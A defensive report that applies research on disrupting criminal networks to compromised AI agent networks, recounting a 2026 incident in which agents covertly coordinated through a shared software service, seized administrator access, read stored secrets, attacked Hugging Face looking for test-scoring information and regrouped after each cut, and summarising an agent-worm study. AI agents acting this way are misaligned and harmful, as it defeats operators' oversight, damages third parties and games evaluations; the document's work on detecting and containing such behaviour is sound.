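*The web of federal crimes in Brazil* (Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves, 2018) covers a much larger network of 23,666 people under federal investigation and 35,913 ties. The network's largest component had 9,887 people in 91 tightly knit communities. Removing about 2% of the people, or 2% of the ties, detached all the communities from the core when the removals targeted links between communities. Random removal had to take out 80% of the people or 86% of the ties to fragment the component completely.

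Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves treat an arrest as cutting ties because they consider a prisoner still part of the network. They reserve deletion for people who die or leave crime altogether. If an arrest cuts all of a person's ties, it has the same effect on the rest of the network as deletion. The effects differ when some ties remain, as when an operator stops an agent but leaves its files in a shared folder.

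Real arrests can be far less precise than simulated ones. Between 2014 and 2016, Brazil's federal police raided a dark-web forum for child abuse images. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (Requião da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) compared the arrests with ideal strategies and found that the arrests affected the network about as much as random removal would have. Even good targeting would have had to remove about 60% of the core users to break all the network's connections.

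### When the others look for a replacement

In 2014 Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot published a model in which a criminal network responds to removals. They combined Dutch police intelligence and arrest records from 2008 to 2012 and used them to identify a cannabis-growing network. As Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) explains, the network's roles form a "value chain", in which each step of the business needs particular skills, goods and information. Many people could fill the common roles, but coordinators, growshop owners and specialists, such as those who tampered with the electricity supply, were harder to replace.

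The model repeats two steps:

1. Remove someone. Two of the five strategies choose by position, two by role and one at random.
2. Let the people who had ties to that person look for a replacement through their own contacts. The three versions of this step favour candidates with many ties, favour candidates who are socially close, or choose at random.

None of the five strategies disrupted the network effectively, and in some cases it became more efficient, probably because it had never needed to be efficient before. When people replaced a lost contact, they often formed ties with others who had been far from them in the network, which shortened the paths through it.

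For example, suppose the operator of the software team removes P, and A1 takes over P's job and its channels to B1 and T. The average number of steps between the nine remaining agents falls from 2.5 to 2.1. A1 now has four neighbours, more than any agent had before, so it is also easier to notice.

Duijn and colleagues expected the same thing to happen to criminals over time. Repeated disruption makes a network more efficient but also more visible, which gives police a chance to identify the replacements. They therefore recommended sustained pressure rather than a single operation. They also found that recently formed networks were easier to disrupt than established ones.

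One limit of this model is that nobody new can join the network. *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (Marshak, Rombach and colleagues, 2018) adds recruitment. Its network starts with a kingpin and gains a fixed number of recruits at each step, mostly under street-level criminals. Police start at street level and follow links without knowing the whole structure, so a pursuit can reach the kingpin or a dead end. Stopping the network took more resources as it grew, and acting early worked best. Their model assumes that a network ends when police catch its kingpin, but real networks often continue.

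Targeted removal can still work when a network replaces the people it loses. In *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017), Bright, Greenhill and colleagues simulated removals from a network that made and sold methamphetamine, with and without adaptation. When the network adapted, it looked for people with the skills to complete its supply chain. They compared three strategies based on position, two based on resources (money and precursor chemicals) and random removal. Removing the people with the highest betweenness broke up the network in the fewest steps.

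The scale of the attack can matter as much as the choice of target. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulated a darknet drug market using records of 16,847 exchanges among 7,295 users. Removing structurally important users worked well in large-scale attacks. When an attack could affect only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more trade.

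### Networks that police kept watching

Police rarely keep recording a network after arresting its main figures, so there are few real cases to compare with the simulations. One comes from a 2007 study by Carlo Morselli and Katia Petit. Montreal police investigated a drug-import network for two years and seized eleven shipments, but arrested nobody until the end. The network became less centralised as the losses mounted. Because its members all stayed free during the investigation, the study shows how a network responds to seizures but not how it replaces members who are removed.

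Berlusconi (2021), in *Come at the king, you best not miss*, studied traffickers who brought cocaine and hashish from Spain to Italy. Two Italian police forces were watching them. In June 2009, one force arrested a central figure, labelled N3 in the study, because of a miscommunication with the other. The second force kept listening for another year, which made the accident useful for research. Catlin and colleagues later tracked the changing importance of individual traffickers in this network.

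N3 had the highest degree and the highest betweenness. He knew the suppliers, and the group hid drugs in his transport company's trucks.

| | Before the arrest (217 days) | Next 197 days | Last 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People observed | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Pairs who worked together | 146 | 110 | 91 |
| Average partners per person | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Most partners of any one person | 26 | 19 | 18 |
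| Drug shipments organised | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The group lost N3's trucks and its Romanian suppliers, but it kept other contacts in Spain and began to smuggle drugs by car. At first, senior members withdrew from daily work. Later, members passed messages through more intermediaries. For example, one trafficker who had talked to buyers directly began to reach them through a colleague. The network kept operating until July 2010, when police arrested most of its members.

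Family clearly influenced who worked together in all three periods. Berlusconi used a statistical model of which pairs worked together, taking account of the rest of the network. Her estimates imply that the odds of a working tie were about 13 times as high between relatives as between other pairs before the arrest, 7 times as high in the next period and 28 times as high in the last. These estimates are too imprecise to show that family became more important over time.

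This is nearly the opposite of what Duijn and colleagues' model predicted. The real network became sparser and slower, and took about nine months to resume regular shipments. Berlusconi suggests that simulations make recruitment too easy, since traffickers can't trust just anyone who has the right skill. Turnover was still high. Only 27 of the original 63 people appear in the second period, alongside 41 new ones.

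N3's arrest can't explain every change. Police also kept seizing drugs, and the number of phone calls had begun to fall in May, a month before the arrest. Some of the apparent decline could be business that moved to phones the police weren't tapping.

### How arrests can increase crime

Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, offer an explanation for networks that become both harder to see and more active. They combined a model with Dutch police data on 295 people and 603 ties. In the model, each person chooses whether to take part in crime and whom to know. Crime pays when people with all the required roles work together. The payoff for taking part is

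b × (crews in which everyone is active) − c × (all crews the person could join),

where a crew is a complete set of roles among a person's contacts and their contacts. The benefit b comes only from active crews, while the cost c comes from every possible crew, because being well connected makes a person visible.

Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.11, the ratio that best fitted the Dutch data. A trader who could join ten crews, two of them active, has a payoff of 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. If arrests elsewhere cut the trader off from six inactive crews, the payoff rises to 2 − 0.44 = 1.56, so the trader has more reason to continue despite having fewer contacts. If the arrests instead break up both active crews and leave four inactive ones, the payoff falls to −0.44. The same number of arrests can therefore give the trader more or less reason to continue.

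People in the model also make mistakes. The chance that someone prefers crime is 1/(1 + e^(−payoff/ε)), where a larger ε means more random choices. At the fitted ε of 11, the trader's chance rises only from 52% to 54%. People who could join many active crews have larger payoffs, so they choose less randomly.

Van Elteren and colleagues then simulated arrests, which isolated people from the network. After random arrests, many networks returned to their earlier state. Arresting people with high betweenness was most effective, but the reduction in crime did not last. Arresting people by role could raise or lower criminal activity. Activity changed by up to 50%, depending on the starting state and the intervention.

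These figures make the reaction look larger than an average would, because the researchers recorded the largest change after each intervention, including brief surges. The model also treats all ties as equal and assumes that influence always runs both ways. University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), a summary of the study, explains that action against central people can still work under specific conditions, and recommends watching how a network changes after each intervention.

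Van Elteren and colleagues use a real operation, Venetic, as an example, but its results are hard to interpret. In 2020 the joint French, British and Dutch operation led to more than 800 arrests. Months later, Dutch authorities reported massive drug seizures in Rotterdam. The seizures show that drugs were still arriving, but police can also seize more because they have become better at finding drugs.

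### Removing leaders

A leader can matter for reasons that a map of contacts doesn't show, such as authority or the ability to settle disputes. Kathleen Carley, Ju-Sung Lee and David Krackhardt proposed in 2002 that a removal destabilises a network if it slows the flow of information, makes it harder for the group to reach decisions, or makes the group worse at its tasks. Carley and Maksim Tsvetovat later simulated covert organisations whose members, acting on limited information, try to complete a task while a law enforcement organisation tries to stop them. In such a model, a group can lose its most central member and still finish its task.

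Research has reached opposite conclusions about whether removing a terrorist group's leader hastens its end. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which governments targeted leaders. It found that groups that lost leaders were less likely to collapse than groups that didn't, and that older, larger and religious groups were especially resilient. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) followed 207 groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that losing a leader made a group end sooner. The effect was largest for young groups and almost disappeared once a group was about twenty years old.

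Jordan and Price disagree partly because they allowed different amounts of time for a group to collapse. Jordan counted a removal as successful if the group was inactive for the following two years, whereas Price measured how long groups survived, so a slow decline could still count. Governments may also target the leaders of the strongest groups, which would make removal look less effective in a simple comparison. Despite their different conclusions, both studies found that established groups are harder to destroy by removing their leaders.

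Gabriela Calderón and colleagues (2015) found that removing cartel leaders in Mexico increased both cartel-related killings and homicides among the rest of the population. Most of the increase in cartel-related killings came within six months, while the effect on other homicides lasted longer. Jason Lindo and María Padilla-Romo (2018) also found large and lasting increases in homicide where the government captured a leader, and smaller ones elsewhere in that cartel's territory. Violence may rise because deputies fight over the succession and rivals attack the weakened cartel.

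The same strategy has a much better reputation in Colombia, where US drug enforcement officials credit it with a large part in the collapse of Pablo Escobar's Medellín cartel. Marshak and colleagues describe Mexico's results as mixed. Other traffickers can take over a collapsed cartel's trade, so neither country's record shows whether removing leaders reduces the supply of drugs.

### Why the studies disagree

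Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms* (2026) points out that the chosen measure shapes how police define disruption. After N3's arrest, shipments fell from ten to one, which was a clear success, but the number of people involved rose from 63 to 68, which was a failure by that measure. The effect on the wider drug market may have been negligible. *Law Enforcement Strategies to Disrupt Illicit Drug Markets* (Dandurand, 2021) reviewed several kinds of police action and found that none seemed to have a lasting effect on the market.

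How long researchers wait before assessing a network can reverse their result. At the end of 2009, the Italian traffickers had barely managed one shipment in six months, but by June 2010 they had organised three more. Duijn and colleagues' model predicts a different sequence, in which a network first becomes more efficient and only later becomes exposed.

How a network reorganises also depends on the type of group. A terrorist cell may need close coordination for one attack, while a drug network has to keep trading. Catlin and colleagues cite research in which terrorist networks became denser as an attack approached, while drug networks became more decentralised, especially under police pressure. Price argued that terrorist groups have particular trouble replacing leaders because they are organised around values rather than profit. When a trade is profitable, people have a reason to replace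 almost anyone who is removed.

Finally, simulation results depend heavily on assumptions about how removed members are replaced. Diviák (2024), in *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, simulated both removals from a real street gang and the gang's recovery, and found that the way the gang recovered mattered more than the immediate damage. Studies that don't simulate recovery, like the Sicilian ones, can show which removals do the most immediate damage but not how long it will last.

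### What recovery depends on, and what may apply to agents

A network recovers easily if other members have the skills it has lost, as was the case for common roles in the cannabis network that Duijn and colleagues studied. Lost equipment also matters. After the Italian traffickers could no longer use N3's trucks, they switched to cars and organised fewer shipments.

The network also has to find a replacement it can trust. Cavallaro and colleagues explain that criminals often find replacements among family and friends, because betrayal is a serious risk and knowing someone's reputation reduces it. This limits the choice of replacements and leaves a trail that police can follow.

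Members have to balance secrecy against efficiency. More direct contacts make work faster but expose more people when police catch one of them. After an arrest, members can accept slower work to stay hidden, as the Italian traffickers did, or reconnect quickly and take the risk, as in Duijn and colleagues' model.

All of this research is about people, so the last column below is inference.

| What recovery requires | In a dark network | Among compromised AI agents |
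|---|---|---|
| The lost skill | Someone has to have it or learn it | A new copy of the same model has it at once, though not the old agent's credentials or private memory |
| A trusted replacement | Often a relative or friend, found over weeks or months | A copy needs no kinship or reputation, only a computer to run on and a channel |
| Secrecy | Intermediaries and fewer calls slow the work | An extra intermediary may add only seconds |

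If this is right, compromised agents could recover much faster than criminals. The Italian traffickers needed nine months, but agents that can start copies of themselves might need minutes. The most useful things to take away would then be those that copying doesn't reproduce. For example, another agent could start a new D, but the copy couldn't release anything without D's release credential.

Distrust makes traffickers hesitate to work with strangers, but an AI agent may accept instructions from any other agent that can reach it. An operator therefore can't count on compromised agents being slow to find partners, and has to use access controls to restrict which agents they can reach.

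Secrecy is the least clear parallel between criminal networks and compromised agent networks. Infectious text can't react to a removal, but a human attacker, or agents that have deviated on their own, might become more careful, as the traffickers did. Fewer messages after a removal could then mean either that the compromise is ending or that it has moved to channels the operator isn't watching. The drop in the traffickers' phone calls is ambiguous in the same way.

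The advantage of acting early probably carries over to AI agents. Duijn and colleagues, Marshak and colleagues and Price used three very different methods, and all found that young networks or groups were easier to stop. A group of agents may be young for only minutes or hours. After a night of work, a compromised group may already have extra copies, spare credentials and notes in several folders, and removing its first member the next morning would then achieve much less.

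## What AI agents did after a removal, and how to check that a cut holds

Studies of criminal networks suggest that compromised agents might regroup quickly, but they can't show that agents do. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is more direct evidence. Misbehaving agents were communicating again within three days of OpenAI's first cut. OpenAI doesn't describe any return after much broader shutdowns in late July.

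Two detailed reports from August 2026 describe what happened. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole incident. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, concentrating on July 7–13 and using about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which sometimes made mistakes. OpenAI is almost the only source for events after July 13.

### The first cut and the new message board

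The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each worked in its own container, and nobody meant them to communicate. But they all fetched software from one shared service, Artifactory, where agents in training runs had been leaving each other notes since May. The agents deviated on their own, with no attacker involved.

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. They didn't know that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and the investigation uncovered the break-in.

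OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version went online early the next day without the old messages and with the known weaknesses blocked. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered.

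Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the first agents that METR and Redwood Research could trace started at about 21:00 UTC. According to OpenAI's records, an agent wrote to a new board at 16:01 the next day. This board took a different form from the old one. METR and Redwood Research put its first real message at about 23:00, and found a smaller board elsewhere in Artifactory that was about five hours older. On either account, the agents were communicating again within about a day of the restart.

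Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored.

### Why wiping the board didn't work

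The agent that started the main board didn't know about the smaller one. At least two agents therefore had the same idea independently, and stopping either of them in time would probably have made little difference. The wipe had removed the messages but left the conditions that produced them:

- **The model.** OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the period when agents were using the old board. Its later review found that training had rewarded some improvised communication, which probably made the idea of a message board more likely to occur to the model. Deleting messages doesn't change a model's weights.
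- **The tasks.** No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.
- **The shared service.** Agents could still write to a place where other agents could read.

OpenAI's explanation of the model's role is plausible, but it comes from reading the agents' reasoning afterwards. A proper test would compare this model with one trained without access to a board.

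The board also helped agents recover from interruptions. Containers sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, but its posts remained on the board. METR and Redwood Research found that one agent came across messages it didn't remember writing. Some agents seem to have backed up their notes on the board for this reason. Restoring an agent to a clean state is therefore not enough if it can still read what it wrote while compromised.

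### What happened when the coordinators stopped

The agent that founded the main board had a limited budget for its task. About ten hours after its first message, it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor organised several large projects and sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others.

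Removing the successor would have been worthwhile, but around nine in ten assignments came from other agents. The board had also replaced its first central agent within hours, while that agent was still running. By comparison, the Italian drug traffickers who lost their central figure needed about nine months to resume regular shipments.

The attack on Hugging Face had its own coordinators, and METR and Redwood Research identified eleven. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that morning all eleven coordinators were gone, and activity against Hugging Face then fell considerably. METR and Redwood Research don't know why the runs ended, but suspect an outside process killed them.

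This isn't a clean test of whether removing hubs works, because many ordinary agents stopped along with the coordinators, and the drop might only reflect how many agents were left. METR and Redwood Research also partly attribute the drop to a lack of results that would help agents trick the test's scoring. The founder's successor had assigned agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test, and seems to have lost interest when they found none. A clean test would stop eleven coordinators in some networks and eleven randomly chosen agents in others, at the same stage of the work.

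The harm also continued without the coordinators. Agents downloaded source code from Hugging Face at 00:50 on July 13, more than 23 hours after the mass stop. Later that morning, agents regained administrator access to Artifactory. By then, a different agent had become an important coordinator. It was among the first to sign its messages cryptographically, a practice that agents adopted after one accidentally impersonated another. Agents that discovered the board after July 13 copied the practice from earlier messages.

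Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. In the transcripts, one agent considered making itself a new access token, found that it couldn't, and waited. Another thought the error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. A third told the board that a credential no longer worked. An agent that goes quiet after a cut may just be waiting for its access to return.

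### What the next agents found

On July 19, agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found material that the July 13 agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read, and used it to regain administrator access. They didn't need any contact with the July 13 agents, so stopping all of those earlier agents would not have prevented this.

A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 that day, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account.

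OpenAI then widened its response. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. That day they also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research containers' access to Artifactory. They later removed Artifactory from that environment altogether. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of internal research models. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On July 29, it still had to shut down one more checkpoint, a little-used saved version of a model from the same family.

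| Date | What stopped or disappeared | What was still there | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Nothing | The agents, their board and their access | An outage on July 4 |
| July 5–6 | The old service, its messages and the agents' credentials | The model, the unsolved tasks and a shared place to write | A new board on July 8 |
| July 12 | Many agents, including eleven coordinators | The board, stolen credentials and other agents | Less activity, but more thefts and a new coordinator |
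| July 13 | Access to Hugging Face | Material left in Artifactory | A different model regained administrator access on July 19 |
| July 20 | The evaluation, the message repositories, the extra accounts and the containers' network access | Models of the same family in other work | Wider shutdowns on July 23, 25 and 29 |

OpenAI does not report that the activity returned after these shutdowns, but it removed so much at once that nobody can tell which steps were necessary. The case is also unusual because the main model was unreleased and trained to be very persistent, and the agents ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

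According to the same page, OpenAI at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies. The difference affects what an operator removes. An operator who sees a security problem fixes the vulnerability and restarts the same agents, which is close to what OpenAI did in early July. If the model's own behaviour is part of the cause, its other copies and descendants are also suspect.

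In the ten-agent software team, the operator could stop A2, cut its group's channels (P-A1 and M-B2) and clean up what A2 left in M's folder. If A2 had gone wrong without any outside instruction, the operator would also have to examine every other agent that runs on the same model, including those that never exchanged a message with A2.

### Why cleaned agents catch the infection again

At OpenAI, new agents repeated what earlier ones had done. A cleaned agent can also catch a self-copying infection again from a neighbour. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied this using OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that had more than 40,000 active copies.

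The 2,250 trials ran on an isolated test network, with agents built on five models. A trial counted as a success if the infection saved itself in the target's settings, acted after a restart and then passed itself on. The success rate was 84% for the least resistant model, Minimax-M2.5, and 40% for the most resistant, Kimi-K2.5. In all 90 further trials, the infection was still in the agent's settings after five restarts, so someone had to clean it out.

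Zhang and colleagues then projected how such an infection would spread among 40,000 agents. In each cycle, every infected agent meets k others and infects each with probability s. The operator then cleans a share c of the infected agents, which can catch the infection again. At first almost every contact is healthy, so one infected agent becomes 1 + k × s infected agents before cleaning. For the infection to shrink, cleaning has to leave fewer than one of them:

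(1 + k × s) × (1 − c) < 1, which means c > 1 − 1/(1 + k × s).

If each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and each contact has a 0.84 chance of infecting, 100 infected agents become 520 in one cycle. Cleaning half leaves 260, so the outbreak still grows. The operator has to clean more than 81% per cycle to make it shrink. If the chance is 0.40, the 100 become 300, and the operator has to clean more than 67%.

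If cleaning falls short of this, the infection settles at a level where new infections balance the cleaning. The projection puts the infected share at

1 + ln(1 − c)/ln(1 + k × s).

When the operator cleans half of the infected agents per cycle, this gives 58% for the least resistant model and 37% for the most resistant. If the operator cleans only 5%, between 95% and 97% of agents stay infected. The same formulas show how much fewer contacts would help:

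| Contacts per cycle | Success rate | Cleaning needed per cycle | Share still infected if half are cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 81% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 67% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 63% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 44% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 46% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 29% | 0% |

These projections assume even mixing, and nobody has observed an outbreak like this among real OpenClaw users. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, because ordinary conversation would dilute the infectious messages and people might notice them. But in a network with a few very busy agents, an infection could survive more cleaning than the formula suggests.

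The projection may also understate the danger, since it counts only infections that led to the harmful action. Some agents blocked that action but still passed the infection on. With Kimi-K2.5, the infection spread in 55% of trials, which would raise the cleaning needed from 67% to 73%.

Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Restricting the commands that agents can run, a common defence, produces many of them. In the team's trials, the harmful action never succeeded under this restriction, but the infection still saved itself in 75% of trials and spread in 70%, almost as often as without it. An operator who watched only for harmful actions would think the outbreak was over.

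Another defence blocked every infection by running the agents' tools in a container that discarded all changes at the end of each session. The infection could not persist between sessions, so the operator had nothing to clean.

If agents need to keep their files, the safest approach is to clean the agents while they are paused. Paused agents have no contacts, so k is zero and every cleaned agent stays clean. If the operator cleaned half of the remaining infected agents in each cycle, 16 would fall to 8, then 4, 2 and 1. Cleaned agents should then stay away from agents still waiting to be cleaned and from any unchecked folder.

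### Signs that the network is regrouping

Suppose the operator of the software team has cut P-A1 and M-B2, leaving A1, A2, A3 and M in quarantine. The incident at OpenAI suggests what to look for next:

| Sign | What it might look like in the team | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A new channel | A1 and B1 start writing to the same new folder | Agents started a new board within about a day of the restart |
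| Use of an old artifact | B2 opens a copy of a note that A2 wrote before the cut | A different model used material that earlier agents had left behind |
| An old role in a new place | A1 starts giving the other coders instructions that used to come from A2 | Another agent was coordinating by July 13 |
| Activity from a removed agent | A job that A2 scheduled runs at midnight | Scripts posted to the board after the agents that wrote them had finished |

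The operator can find new channels by redrawing the map from fresh records and comparing it with the map from before the cut. Repeating this after every restart helps, since a restart gives agents another chance to find a way around the cut. Watching only the old channel is not enough. METR and Redwood Research found agents communicating in several other parts of Artifactory and through outside services, although the main board carried most of the traffic.

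An operator needs an alarm on reads as well as writes, because agents can still open artifacts that a suspect wrote before its removal. The operator can record every attempt to do so. If an attempt succeeds, the agent may now be infected and needs checking.

When one agent takes over another's role, the rankings by position change. If the operator stops A2, M has no neighbour left inside the quarantined group. A new edge between M and A1 would mean that A1 had taken A2's place. Healthy agents also fill gaps, so a new edge doesn't prove compromise. Agents on OpenAI's board sometimes filled gaps without a succession plan. When one agent went silent and a file it looked after disappeared, a teammate announced that it would step in, waited for objections and then uploaded its own copy. The operator should therefore look at what the new coordinator is asking others to do.

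Fewer messages are weak evidence that a cut is holding. Activity on OpenAI's board had dropped a lot by the end of July 13, but six days later agents broke into more of the company's own systems.

### Checking that R has fallen below 1

For a self-copying infection, the operator can estimate the reproduction number by counting new infections in each generation interval and dividing by the count from the interval before. The generation interval is the usual time between an agent becoming infected and infecting another.

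Suppose a network of 100 agents has 8, 5, 3 and 1 new infections in four successive intervals after a cut. The first three groups, 16 agents in total, led to 9 further infections, so R is about 9/16, or 0.56. This estimate may be too low, because detectors may not have found all the newest infections yet. If the last group had six agents instead of one, R would be 14/16, or 0.88. It's better to leave out any interval too recent for the checks to have finished.

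When few infected agents remain, one interval without new infections is weak evidence that the spread has stopped. If the last infected agent infects 1.5 others per interval on average, and infections happen independently, there is a 22% chance that it infects nobody in a given interval, but only about a 1% chance that it infects nobody for three intervals in a row. Real spread is often more uneven than this, as it was in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, so a period without new infections can be more misleading than the calculation suggests.

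How long the operator has to watch depends on how often agents read one another's work. Two coders might exchange messages every few minutes, while D might read T's reports only before a weekly release, so a quiet afternoon would give the operator no information about D. The operator has to watch for at least as long as the slowest agents take to complete their normal routine.

This estimate also covers only infection from agent to agent. It would have missed the case at OpenAI, where new agents independently reinvented the board.

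### Testing the cut on purpose

An operator can test a cut before something goes wrong, using the same kind of random markers that help to map hidden channels. If a B coder can read a new marker planted with A2, the quarantine has a hole, even if no agent has used it yet.

The operator can also test how an agent responds to a message that resembles the infection. For example, the operator could send B2 a harmless request to copy a meaningless phrase into its notes and pass it on. If the phrase then appears in B3's notes, the protected group could still spread a real infection. These tests should run on copies of the agents with no access to live systems.

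One test is not enough to show that a cut holds, because an infection that fails at first may succeed on a later attempt. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the infection succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 in 22% of first attempts, but in 40% of trials when it could try up to three times.

The operator can also set tripwires, such as a fake password that no agent has a reason to use. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems, along with automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work.

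OpenAI monitors its agents' reasoning, and it now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from this monitoring is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds. If responders had applied the 30-minute rule to the alert of July 19, they would have paused the activity at about 12:33, roughly two hours before agents began reading the 956 secrets.

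### Letting agents back in

To decide whether to readmit an agent, the operator again weighs two harms, the harm expected from letting back in an agent that may still be compromised and the harm of keeping it out. With the earlier figures, an extra week without one coder does 1 unit of harm and a compromised coder would do 10, so it makes sense to readmit A2 once its chance of being compromised is below 10%.

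Suppose one flag put the chance that A2 is compromised at 49%, and a clean copy isn't available. The operator gives A2 a test that healthy agents pass 95% of the time and compromised ones 30% of the time. Passing lowers the chance to 23%, and passing a second, independent test lowers it to 9%, just enough to readmit A2. At least one of the tests should hand the agent half-finished harmful work, since good behaviour on normal tasks is weak evidence that it would refuse to continue such work.

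A good test result doesn't help much if the agent goes back to the conditions that caused the trouble. Before readmitting any agent, the operator should be able to confirm that:

- someone has found the likely cause and fixed it, including tasks that agents can't complete by permitted means;
- the agent starts from a clean state with new credentials, and nothing it reads at startup comes from a suspect;
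- markers no longer cross the cut, and no agent has used an old artifact or set off a tripwire;
- R has stayed below 1 for several generation intervals, if the problem was an infection;
- a named person has approved the return and can reverse it immediately.

OpenAI now decides on readmission separately for each kind of work, with controls covering the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk cybersecurity tests did not get automatic approval to restart. OpenAI's new incident plan will also specify who can approve a restoration.

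Tests should match the conditions in which the agent will work. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. Passing a test with those protections in place therefore doesn't show that a model is safe without them.

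It also makes sense to reopen channels one at a time, starting with those that restore the most work. If something goes wrong after a channel reopens, the operator then has only one new channel to investigate. In the software team, reopening P-A1 would raise releases from 6 fixes a week back to 12. M-B2 can stay closed longer, because the team can release everything without it and it leads to the folder most likely to hold old notes.

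When the model itself may be compromised, the operator has to test and readmit it as a whole rather than clear agents one by one, because a new copy of A2 would have the same weights as the old one. The operator also has to keep a list of the model's saved versions and of any models trained from it. That list should include versions that hardly anyone uses, because OpenAI needed six more days to shut down the last known checkpoint after staff had reported the whole model family stopped.
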